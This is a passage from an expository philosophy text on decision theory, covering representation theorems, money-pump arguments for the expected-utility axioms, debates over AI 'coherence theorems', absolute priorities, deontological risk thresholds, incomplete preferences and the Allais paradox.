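Both satisfy the axioms, and the logarithm of wealth is a utility function for both. But that doesn't mean Otto calculates an expectation of anything. If he wants every dollar equally strongly, the logarithm doesn't measure how strong his desires are, and he doesn't choose by averaging them.

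We can do the same with beliefs. In 2000 Lyle Zynda described an agent whose degrees of belief are not probabilities but whose preferences are the same as an expected utility maximiser's. In one version of his example, we multiply every probability by 9 and add 1, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. For the walker with the umbrella, the 0.6 chance of rain becomes 6.4 and the 0.4 chance of dry weather becomes 4.6. The agent values an act by multiplying each utility by the degree of belief, subtracting the utility once, and adding up the results. With utilities of 0 for getting wet, 5 for being dry with the umbrella and 10 for being dry without it, the two acts have these values:

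- leaving the umbrella: (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36
- taking the umbrella: 10 × 5 − 5 = 45

These are 9 times the expected utilities of 4 and 5, so the walker still takes the umbrella.

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser without being one. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless bank teller, but it isn't one. If Sherlock Holmes kept all his preferences but acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires, the theorem would still assign him his old probabilities and utilities, even though they would no longer match what he believed and desired.

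A defender of the theorem might settle for saying that people ought to act *as if* they were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this "gives up the game", because it only repeats the starting assumption that preferences should satisfy the axioms. This is a serious objection to anyone who hoped to derive a rule about strength of desire from the axioms, but it shouldn't trouble Dreier, who thinks the only advice is to satisfy the axioms.

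Some of these rival descriptions may differ only in notation. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, compares them to different ways of measuring length. If we lay a 2-metre board end to end with a 3-metre board, we ordinarily add the numbers. But we could instead label the boards 100 and 1,000, which are 10 to the power of their lengths, and multiply the labels to get 100,000. The boards and the way their lengths combine are still the same. Elliott argues that Zynda's degrees of belief are likewise just another notation for probabilities, because they have the same structure and play the same part in producing preferences.

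By this test, Ines and Otto may have the same psychology too. Otto assigns w to each fortune and multiplies, while Ines assigns log w and adds. If nothing else determines how strongly they want each fortune, the question of which of them "really" takes averages has no deeper answer than whether lengths really add. If we have other evidence of how strongly they want each fortune, such as introspection, the difference could be real.

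Elliott treats some rival descriptions as more than a change of notation. Suppose two directors both bet on the regulator approving a drug as if the probability were 0.49. The first is 49 per cent confident of approval and neutral about risk. The second is 70 per cent confident, but squares this number before using it to weight the better result of a bet, which also gives 0.49. To match the first director's bets against approval as well, the second would have to be about 71 per cent confident of rejection, so the second director's degrees of confidence wouldn't obey the laws of probability. Someone who thinks beliefs are real will say that the two directors have different minds, while a constructivist will say that they don't, because they have the same preferences.

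### Can we defend averaging without the theorem?

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, tries to restore the simple picture in which people start with beliefs and desires and use them to decide what to prefer. He objects that the orthodox theory makes the expected utility rule a conceptual necessity when it should be a norm.

He also rejects the most familiar defence of averaging, that it almost certainly gives better results in the long run. A good series of choices can include bad ones, so the success of the series doesn't justify each choice in it. People also make only finitely many choices. In any finite series, an unlucky person can still do badly by following the rule, and we need a further reason to prefer a high probability of a good result to a small chance of the best one. That reason can't simply be that people should choose whatever will probably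 turn out better. A gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit of utility and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 will probably turn out better than doing nothing, but it loses about 9 units on average.

Easwaran's own approach starts with a restricted principle of *dominance*, the idea that you should prefer an act that turns out better whatever happens. He then adds conditions under which you should be indifferent between two acts. If you should prefer A to B, and should be indifferent between B and C, you should prefer A to C, so each new condition adds to the required preferences. Easwaran checks that no addition contradicts an earlier one.

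We can see how such a method could lead to averages by comparing a coin flip that gives a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails with a certain utility of 4. Dominance doesn't rank them, because the flip is better on heads and worse on tails. If we add the condition that moving utility between equally probable states makes no difference, we can move 5 units from heads to tails. The flip is then equivalent to a certain 5, which dominates 4, so we should prefer the flip.

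Someone who is cautious about utility itself will reject the condition about moving utility, because it makes a risky act exactly as good as a safe one. The argument therefore won't persuade the director who values every dollar equally and hates gambling. Easwaran accepts that the theory needs assumptions about as strong as the classical ones. Its advantage is that people who doubt one condition can drop it and keep what the others imply, without proving a new representation theorem.

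The method also covers some choices that expected utility can't rank. Suppose utility is proportional to money, and we compare the St. Petersburg game with a version that pays one extra ducat however the coin lands. Both have infinite expected utility, but the second is better.

### Extending settled preferences to new choices

Even if utilities only summarise preferences, the rule can be useful to people who haven't formed all the preferences that completeness requires. Most people don't have a view about every complicated gamble they might face, but they may have firm views about simple ones. They can work out utilities from these views, then use those utilities to choose between complicated gambles.

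Thoma's chapter begins with someone deciding whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean. She assigns a utility of 200 to a year on a seaworthy boat, 20 to a year on an unseaworthy one and 100 to staying at home. If the boat has a 50 per cent chance of being seaworthy, going has an expected utility of 110, so she should go.

We can add a surveyor who could tell her for certain, before she decides, whether the boat is seaworthy. She would then go if it was and stay at home if it wasn't, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. The survey is worth 40 units to her, as much as she would gain without it if the boat's chance of being seaworthy rose from 50 to about 72 per cent. She may never have thought about what a survey is worth, but the answer follows from how she compares staying at home with simple gambles on the boat.

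Her views don't have to be so precise. Her utilities imply that she would be indifferent between going and staying if the boat had a 44 per cent chance of being seaworthy, but she may be able to say only that the figure is between 40 and 50 per cent. The survey is then worth the same to her as a rise of between 20 and 25 percentage points in the boat's chances. If paying for it would bother her less than losing 20 points, she should pay, and she can decide this without settling the exact figure. Thoma's chapter describes a weaker requirement, that people with incomplete preferences should be able to fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. Several ways of filling them may be permissible, and the rule gives firm advice when they all lead to the same choice.

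If she does the calculation and still doesn't want the survey, she may have left something out, such as a dislike of waiting, or her answers about the simple gambles may have been wrong. Easwaran doubts that we can always find a set of preferences that determines a person's utilities, and asks why we should use those preferences to correct the others rather than the reverse. The axioms don't determine which preferences to revise. It often makes sense to trust judgements about simple cases more, but the reason is psychological, since people get confused by complicated ones.

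Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recall in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage violated his own theory when he first considered a set of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He then decided that his first answers had been a mistake and changed one of them. Somebody else might have kept the answers and given up the axiom they conflicted with.

How much guidance the rule can give also depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, whatever the sailor decides about the survey is her preference, and if it doesn't fit her earlier choices, we can say that her preferences have changed. According to Buchak's (2009) review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez thinks that this prevents the theory from restricting new choices on this interpretation. The theory can still require an agent to make its preferences consistent, but nobody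 else can use it to call a new choice irrational.

Bermúdez also considers counting something as a preference only when a person's choices agree with what they say they prefer. If the sailor says she wants the survey but doesn't book it, she has to decide whether to endorse her statement or her choice. To decide, she would already need a considered preference between the two, which would require another, and so on without end.

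He concludes that a standard for judging choices has authority only if people can also use it to choose. Buchak disagrees, because we can fairly criticise someone for overlooking an option they couldn't have considered while unaware of it. Thoma's chapter separates judging choices from making them in another way. If most people are bad at estimating probabilities and utilities, they may do better by following simple rules of thumb. The sailor could follow a rule of never buying a boat without a survey and, without calculating anything, still make the choice with the highest expected utility.

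## Why should preferences be consistent?

If the only useful advice in decision theory is to satisfy the axioms, someone who violates them may ask what is wrong with doing so. The usual answer is that inconsistent preferences defeat an agent's own aims, by leading it to give up things it wants and get nothing in return. Saying that the person has no utility function doesn't answer the question, because they may not want one.

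The standard illustration is a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. An agent that makes all the trades follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available plan never does worse and sometimes does better. Here, the better plan is to refuse every trade. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to defend all four axioms with arguments of this kind.

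### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson's opening example, which goes back to a paper of 1955, takes place in a dean's office. A new professor could have one of three contracts:

- A: full professor, $5,000
- B: associate professor, $5,500
- C: assistant professor, $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs her only a little pay. But she prefers C to A, because a difference of $1,000 matters more to her than rank. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

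Each swap gave her something she preferred, even after the fee. The money pump requires only that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would pay some amount, however tiny, to get it. If even a cent is too much, the dean can ask her to accept a small chance of losing a cent instead.

But the professor may know about all three offers in advance and reason backwards from the last. If she ever held B, she would pay to swap it for A, so if she accepted B she would end up with A again, having paid $60. She would rather stop at C, having paid the dean only $20 for a contract she prefers to A.

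The dean can get round this by changing the order of the offers. He tells her the whole schedule at the start:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A, and he will make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can have B, and he will make no more offers.
3. If she refuses again, she can choose between C and A.

At step 3 she would choose C. Step 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes step 1 a choice between B and A with $20 less, and she prefers A to B by more than $20. She pays the $20, although she could have kept A for free by refusing the first two offers and choosing A at the end.

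Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised this version in 2020. Its advantage is that every choice the reasoning recommends ends the dealings. In other versions, the professor has to trust herself to choose rationally after she has made a mistake, when she has less reason for such trust.

The argument still assumes that at each step she considers only what she can still get. Gustafsson calls this *decision-tree separability*. At step 3, for example, her choice between A and C can't depend on what she has already refused.

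Some critics think that money pumps prove too much, because they also work on people with consistent preferences. Suppose a stranger offers you $1, then $2 instead, then $3, and so on forever. You can stop whenever you like, but if you accept every offer, you must return all the money and pay a fee. It always seems sensible to accept one more. Gustafsson replies that, with foresight, you would refuse the first offer if you expected to accept all the later ones. You will still miss a larger sum whenever you stop, so he treats only exploitation, not a missed gain, as a sign of irrationality.

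### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences can also lose money. Suppose a collector owns a Fabergé egg, and a dealer has found the collector's long-lost wedding album. The collector has no preference between them, and a dollar either way wouldn't give him one. He might swap the egg for the album, then trade the album and a dollar to get the egg back, even though he would rather have kept the dollar.

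This pump works only if someone without a preference may choose either way each time. The collector doesn't have to make both trades, and if he stops at the album, the dealer has only exchanged it for an egg. Gustafsson thinks that a careful collector would refuse even the first swap, because it might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything he prefers to A.

He then turns this caution against the collector. The dealer announces the following schedule:

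1. The collector can pay $1 to keep the egg, and the dealer will go away.
2. If he refuses, he can pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap the egg for the album.
4. If he refuses a third time, he can choose between keeping the egg for free and taking the album for $1.

At step 4 he might choose either. If he refuses the album at step 3, he might end up paying a dollar for something he could have had for free, and he can't get anything he prefers to it. So he would take the album. At step 2 he is therefore choosing between the album and the egg with $2 less, and might choose either. If he refuses at step 1, he might lose $2 instead of $1, and again he can't get anything he prefers. So he pays the dollar, although he could have kept the egg for free. The argument assumes separability and a cautious rule of avoiding any option that may turn out worse and can't turn out better.

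Completeness requires only that an agent would arrive at a ranking of any two things if it compared them, so requiring preferences between every pair is less absurd than it may seem. Gustafsson's analogy is a calculator, which doesn't store the answer to every sum but can work it out.

Another argument against gaps involves no trades. Suppose a director of the drug company can't compare profit with lives, and prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as good on average for both and better for one. The director can choose Y ($0.3 million profit, 50 lives saved) or a coin flip between X ($1 million profit, no lives saved) and Z (no profit, 100 lives saved). The flip averages $0.5 million and 50 lives, so the director prefers it to Y. But they have no preference between Y and either X or Z. They therefore prefer the flip to Y even though they know they won't prefer either outcome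 of the flip to Y.

This violates Negative Dominance, which allows us to prefer one lottery to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) presents the conflict as a reason to reject gaps, but considers giving up Negative Dominance instead, since it seems backwards for principles about gambles to settle how outcomes compare. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) keeps both the gaps and the principle by weakening the independence axiom. The director's preferences are odd, but the flip offers more profit on average with no average loss of lives, so it isn't obvious that they should give it up.

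### A pump for independence

Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million. These preferences, a version of an example by Allais, violate independence because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with the same one-third chance of nothing mixed into each.

Suppose someone has a ticket that gives her a two-thirds chance of reaching a coin flip for $3 million, and so a one-third chance of winning. A dealer promises that if she reaches the flip, he will let her swap it for a certain $1 million. She knows that she would accept, so her ticket is now in effect a two-thirds chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the original gamble. The dealer offers to withdraw his promise for $100, payable whatever happens, and she agrees. She could have kept the original gamble for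 free by ignoring the promise and taking the flip.

The pump relies on the assumption that she would choose the million when the time came, because she would then consider only the two options in front of her. It does not require her preferences to be complete, but it rules out only reversals of preference. The independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also forbids a preference from turning into indifference, and to rule that out, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity as well. His argument for transitivity relies on completeness, so if the pump against gaps fails, much of the rest of his case fails too.

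For continuity, Gustafsson has only something close to a money pump. The director who compares lotteries by average lives saved, and uses profit only to break ties, would give up $1 million for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving one more life. Anyone who sold the director such a chance would almost certainly get the money without saving anyone. Gustafsson finds this fanatical, but admits that the director might be justified if it were rational to value a life infinitely more than money.

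### Could the agent stick to a plan?

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could escape money pumps by *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan and following it even when it would otherwise choose differently. The professor could decide at the start to refuse all the dean's offers. When the dean finally offers her C, she refuses that too, and keeps A and her $20.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how adopting a plan might protect the professor from the money pump, and rejects them all. If she still prefers C at the last step, he thinks it is irrational for her to refuse it. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she now prefers A to C, she has escaped the pump by giving up her circular preferences, which was the argument's recommendation. If the plan makes her unable to accept C, she had an option to bind herself in advance that was not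 on the dean's schedule. She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it, though this raises the question of what may count as part of an outcome.

Gustafsson's objection to refusing C is less convincing than his others. By refusing, the professor ends up with A, which she prefers to A with $20 less. In money-pump arguments, the case against circular preferences is that they cost the agent money, so it is awkward to call a way of choosing irrational when it saves that money. Gustafsson would answer that by the last step the $20 is no longer at stake. The dispute is about whether rationality applies to whole plans or to each choice separately. Money-pump arguments can't settle this, because they rest on the assumption that rationality applies to each choice.

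Brian Hedden defends the victims of money pumps in another way, by comparing them to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. We don't usually call the players irrational when they betray each other, so perhaps a person whose earlier and later selves fail to cooperate isn't irrational either. Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, whereas the professor's preferences stay the same, so we would expect her to be able to cooperate with herself.

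### Is there a coherence theorem?

Writers on AI use money pumps to argue that sufficiently advanced systems will act as expected utility maximisers. They often appeal to "coherence theorems". According to Arbital's online explanation, *Coherence theorems*, these broadly show that an agent must be following dominated strategies if we can't view its behaviour as fitting a consistent ordering of preferences. The writers then argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would not follow dominated strategies.

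In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage specify which preferences we can represent with a utility function, and do not concern dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that people whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments try to show that agents without such preferences will pursue dominated strategies, but they depend on assumptions that one can reject.

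Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded with a small theorem. It assumes that an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and that nobody can make money by leading it through a series of moves back to where it started. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah noted that it assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. They came to agree about the mathematics, and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or just omitted an assumption.

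Thornley's own counterexample is an agent with gaps in its preferences that never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the collector followed this policy, he could swap the egg for the album, but would then refuse to pay a dollar to swap back. The policy also protects him from the dealer's four-step schedule. Once he has refused to pay $1 for the egg, he won't pay $2 for it. If he refuses the free album, he won't later pay a dollar for it. He can therefore refuse the dealer's first demand and still end up with either the egg or the album without paying anything.

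The policy never makes an agent act against a strict preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it reasons backwards. Suppose the agent turned down A for a choice between B and C, and the policy now forbids B because B is worse than A. This would go against a strict preference only if the agent preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice wouldn't have turned down A for two worse options.

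Gustafsson had already discussed a policy of this kind as a modest form of resolute choice, in which the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to abandon the plan. He argues that rationality can't require this. When the collector holds the album and the dealer offers him the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar, he has already lost the chance to keep the egg for free. That loss is a sunk cost and gives him no reason to refuse the offer.

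Thornley answers that the argument about AI concerns what advanced systems will do, not what they are rationally required to do. Somebody could build an AI that follows the policy whether or not past options give it a reason to. This defeats the prediction about AI, since nobody can money-pump an agent that reliably follows the policy. It doesn't refute Gustafsson's claim about rationality, because a person who asks why they should follow the policy still needs a reason. Wanting to avoid money pumps isn't enough, because they could avoid them just as well by filling the gap in their preferences.

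The policy does fill some gaps in practice. After the collector swaps the egg for the album, he acts as if he preferred the album to the egg with a dollar less. As an agent turns down more options, its choices look more like those of an expected utility maximiser. But an agent might never turn down a wide enough range of options to fill all its gaps.

Some researchers want AI systems to have such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI safety requires incomplete preferences. It considers a machine that people can switch off. The machine should not block a shutdown they want or cause one they don't want, and its preferences about shutdown should be independent of its other preferences. If the paper is right, designers have a reason to leave gaps in a system's preferences, and may also want a policy like Thornley's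 to make them harmless.

### Losses without an exploiter

Few people ever meet a dealer who runs money pumps, and most would soon stop trading with one. Gustafsson doesn't think this matters. He considers preferences irrational if they would force someone to pay for nothing in a possible situation, even one that never arises. In his view, people who change their preferences to escape a pump have recognised that their old ones were irrational. But an agent that will never face a pump has little practical reason to change.

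Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes how inconsistent choices can cause a loss even when nobody exploits them. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he spends the same amount but saves one person instead of thirty. To avoid such mistakes, he has to choose as if he had a single price for a life, perhaps $500,000, and accept only projects that cost less than this per life. He doesn't have to care about money or ever think of the figure. The rule is only approximate when projects are large, because he may not be able to afford the best one.

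The same reasoning applies if Robert gives more weight to the young. Suppose he gives up saving eight old people to save two children, and elsewhere gives up saving two children to save four old people. If he had made the opposite choice both times, he would have saved just as many children and four more old people, which is better whatever he thinks a child's life is worth compared with an old person's.

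Economists use a similar idea to measure how inconsistent shoppers are. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper buys one basket of goods for $11 when a second basket costs $8. Later, at different prices, the shopper buys the second basket for $9 when the first costs $7. A trader who bought each basket at the other day's price and sold it to the shopper would spend $15 and collect $20, a profit of 25 per cent of what the shopper spent. A third purchase creates two more cycles of inconsistent choices, worth 12.5 and 20 per cent. The money pump index is the average of the three, about 19 per cent. The trader is imaginary, but the shopper could have saved $5 by buying the first two baskets in the opposite order.

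*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which John Wentworth and David Lorell posted in 2024, makes the argument without trades or prices. An agent makes a series of moves whose results are certain, and cares only about its final situation. Suppose a traveller can move between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose every hour, and cares only about where they are at midnight. Their policy is to stay where they are. In Berkeley they choose Berkeley over San Jose, and in San Jose they choose San Jose over Berkeley. If both choices are best, the two cities must be equally good to them. The same is true of every pair, so the policy is optimal only for a traveller who doesn't care where they end up.

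If an agent chooses A over B in one situation and B over A in another at the same stage, its policy can be optimal only if A and B lead to equally good endings. If such reversals link all the possible endings, the policy is optimal only for an agent indifferent among them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their theorem leaves out uncertainty. It also requires that only the ending has value. If earlier steps could have value too, any policy would be optimal for some set of values.

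A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that the theorem seems to assume that the agent assigns utilities to outcomes and tries to maximise them. This matters for the traveller, who may have no view about which city is best, and so no reason to move. They never end up anywhere they like less than where they began, so their policy doesn't defeat their aims. The theorem shows that they aren't maximising any non-constant utility function, but it doesn't show that they have lost anything.

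Becoming consistent also takes effort. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as one reason to expect agents to behave like utility maximisers, but calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions to compare. If its inconsistencies cost it $5 a year and removing them would take $50 worth of effort each year, it is better off, by its own standards, leaving them alone.

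### Does the agent have a reason to reform?

The AI researcher Katja Grace has asked why an inconsistent agent should regard a money pump as bad at all. The professor lost $60 and prefers having the money. But she also regarded each of the three swaps as an improvement, even after paying for it. If she is worse off by one comparison and better off by a chain of three, why should she reform her preferences because of the one and ignore the three?

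Inconsistency can also spread from some preferences to others. Suppose someone is always indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Then they value $1 and $2 equally, and repeating the exchange extends this to any sum. If they also think a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple at the higher price and two at the lower. Such an agent could equally well conclude that it would be better to become consistent or to become less consistent.

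To answer Grace, we have to give some of the agent's preferences more authority than others. The professor can be sure that she prefers her original contract to the same contract with $60 less, because the two differ only in money. She could more easily be wrong about one of her other comparisons, which weigh rank against pay. Robert has a clearer reason to change, because he never doubts that he wants to save lives, and his inconsistent spending saves fewer than it could. But an agent that held all its circular preferences as firmly as its preference for money might have no reason of its own to change.

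In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a link between consistency and the pursuit of goals. Grace observes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to consider themselves indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more consistent over time. This suggests that they trust some of their preferences more than others.

Even agents with a good reason to change their preferences can't learn from a money pump which ones to change, just as the circular director couldn't learn it from the axioms. As Yudkowsky notes, an agent with any consistent order avoids paying to go round in circles, so the professor could rank her contracts in any of six ways. The woman with the ticket could take the safer gamble in both cases or the riskier one in both. The collector could decide that the album is worth more than the egg, less, or the same.

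## Which goals break the axioms?

The professor can become consistent and still care about both rank and pay, but some other agents would have to give up part of what they care about. No axiom rules out wanting a particular outcome, however strange. The axioms do restrict how an agent may trade off outcomes under uncertainty, and some widely held values conflict with those restrictions. Describing the outcomes in more detail can often remove the conflict, so we keep the descriptions fixed for now.

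### Absolute priorities

Suppose a health minister wants to save lives but would not accept any increase in the probability of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, however many lives were at stake. She prefers saving a million people to saving nobody, and saving nobody to the catastrophe. The continuity axiom requires that, if the chance of catastrophe is small enough, she prefer a gamble that either saves the million or causes the catastrophe to saving nobody for certain. She never does, so she has no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

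In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein considers someone whose absolute priority is to prevent the endless torture of infinitely many people, and sees no good argument that this is incoherent. A utility function can still represent such an agent's top priority. To show this, Fallenstein calls one lottery *much better* than another if it stays better after any sufficiently small change in the probabilities of both. For the minister, saving a million people is not much better than saving nobody, because a tiny added chance of catastrophe would reverse her preference. But a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is much better than a 2 per cent chance, whatever else happens to anyone.

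If there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's preferences satisfy the other three axioms, the stricter comparison satisfies all four, so it has a utility function. The minister's utility function is 0 for the catastrophe and 1 for every other outcome. An option's expected utility is then its probability of avoiding the catastrophe, and she always prefers the option more likely to avoid it.

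To break ties, she needs a second number. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of utilities, ranked in order of priority, can represent preferences that satisfy every axiom except continuity. We compare lists as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second entry only if the first entries are equal. Suppose three policies have these probabilities of avoiding the catastrophe and average numbers of lives saved:

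- 0.99 and 1,000 lives
- 0.99 and 5,000 lives
- 0.9900001 and no lives

The minister prefers the second policy to the first, and the third to both.

Fallenstein doubts that the second number would matter much in practice. With three possible outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle, and the lotteries with a given probability of catastrophe lie along a line. Two options would fall on the same line only by coincidence. People often judge two probabilities to be equal, but mainly because they can't estimate them any better. If two policies look equally safe to the minister, she might find a slight difference by calculating more carefully, and that difference matters more to her than any number of lives. She should therefore keep calculating and never get to counting lives. Fallenstein suspects that people who thought this through wouldn't want such priorities, which is a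 different objection from saying that the priorities are inconsistent.

### Moral prohibitions under risk

Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, have held that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. If killing an innocent person is one of them, you may not do it even to save a thousand others. But almost anything you do might kill somebody. If reducing the risk of a violation always came first, as avoiding catastrophe does for the minister, you couldn't drive a friend to the airport, since you might hit a pedestrian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as implausibly fanatical.

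Giving a violation a utility of minus infinity has the same drawback. As Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, an act with a tiny chance of violating the prohibition then has the same expected utility as an act that is certain to violate it.

An absolutist could instead allow an act if its probability of violating the prohibition is below some threshold, such as 10 per cent. Smith and Jackson (2006) challenge this view in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with an example about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but not one who is unaware of the danger.

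Suppose each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one alone, but if you shoot both, the probability of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.154, which is over the threshold. If the absolutist replies that we should judge each shot separately, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hits both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answered in 2008 that the threshold should apply to the risk each person faces, not to the total. Neither skier has more than an 8 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so on their view you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. Michael Huemer objected that this favours spreading risk over many people. You could expose each of a thousand people to a 9.9 per cent risk of death, which would kill 99 of them on average, but not one person to an 11 per cent risk.

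Any particular threshold also seems arbitrary. Tarsney derives one from a principle that hardly anybody rejects. Say you have tickets for a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Watching the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5, apart from any promise. You regard keeping a promise as better than either, and breaking one as worse than either. If the probability that you promised is 0.5, the options compare as follows:

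| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | The game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting, with no promise | 1 | 0.5 |
| The game, with no promise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting does at least as well on every line and better on two, which is called *stochastic dominance*. If the probability of a promise falls to 0.49, the game does better on the third line, and neither option dominates. So an absolutist should paint if the promise is at least as likely as not. Tarsney admits that this threshold is too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and presents it as a minimum that other principles could make stricter.

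Absolute prohibitions can also satisfy all four axioms if saving lives has a limited total value. Suppose saving people is worth less than 100 in total, however many you save, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. You would then never knowingly kill an innocent person to save others. But you would accept a risk of nearly 10 per cent of killing one if enough lives were at stake, so you could drive to the airport. The continuity axiom therefore allows an absolute refusal to kill but rules out an absolute refusal to risk killing. The difficulty is that this requires a limit on the value of saving lives.

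### Values with no common measure

Completeness excludes goals that an agent can't always weigh against each other. Suppose a director of the drug company would give up $5,000 of profit to save a life but wouldn't give up $15,000, and has no view about the amounts in between. No single utility function describes her, but a set of them does. For each price from $5,000 to $15,000, we calculate an outcome's utility by adding its profit to the number of lives saved multiplied by the price. She prefers one lottery to another if it has the higher expected utility at every price. Checking the two extreme prices is enough, because the results for the other prices lie between them:

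| Price of a life | X: $1 million, no lives | Y: $0.3 million, 50 lives | Z: no profit, 100 lives | Coin flip between X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $15,000 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The utilities are in millions. The director prefers the coin flip to Y because the flip scores higher in both rows, but she has no other preference among these four options. She would prefer X to Z only if X's profit rose above $1.5 million, and Z to X only if X's profit fell below $0.5 million.

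Robert Aumann began the study of such agents in 1962. He showed that if we drop completeness and keep suitable versions of the other axioms, at least one utility function still agrees with all the agent's preferences. But a single function also implies preferences that the agent lacks. For example, at a price of $10,000, X is worth 1 million and Y is worth 0.8 million, so the function ranks X above Y, though the director has no preference between them. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can match an incomplete preference relation exactly.

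Such gaps are easy to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jane, an electrician who has never thought much about whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. Jane still meets the weaker requirement that an agent should be able to fill its gaps without breaking the other axioms. So does the director, who could adopt any price between her two limits. The director can also act sensibly without adopting a price, by refusing any option that is worse than another at every price.

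An agent whose preferences violate transitivity can't meet even the weaker requirement. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described such an agent, a man attached to a machine that gives him electric shocks. Its dial goes from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is agony, and he can turn it up but never down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he receives $10,000 each time he turns the dial up by one. At each setting before the last, he prefers to take the money and go one higher. But he would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $10 million.

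His policy of taking the money whenever he can't feel the added pain looks reasonable at each step. But if he had a utility function, the difference in utility between 1,000 and 0 would be the sum of the thousand steps, so if every step were an improvement, the whole series would be too. To become consistent, he has to find at least one step that isn't worth $10,000, even though he won't notice any difference when he takes it.

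### Guarantees and known odds

An agent may be as cautious about money as it likes, because its utility function can reflect this. The independence axiom excludes caring about a feature of the whole gamble, such as whether it guarantees a good result. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives with the following prizes. You draw one of 100 numbered tickets, after choosing first between A and B, and then, in a separate problem, between C and D:

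| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | $500 million | nothing | $100 million |
| C | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| D | $500 million | nothing | nothing |

It seems reasonable to choose A, which guarantees a fortune. It also seems reasonable to choose D, because a 10 per cent chance of $500 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of $100 million. But A and B have the same outcome in the last column, and so do C and D. If we cover that column, A is identical to C, and B to D.

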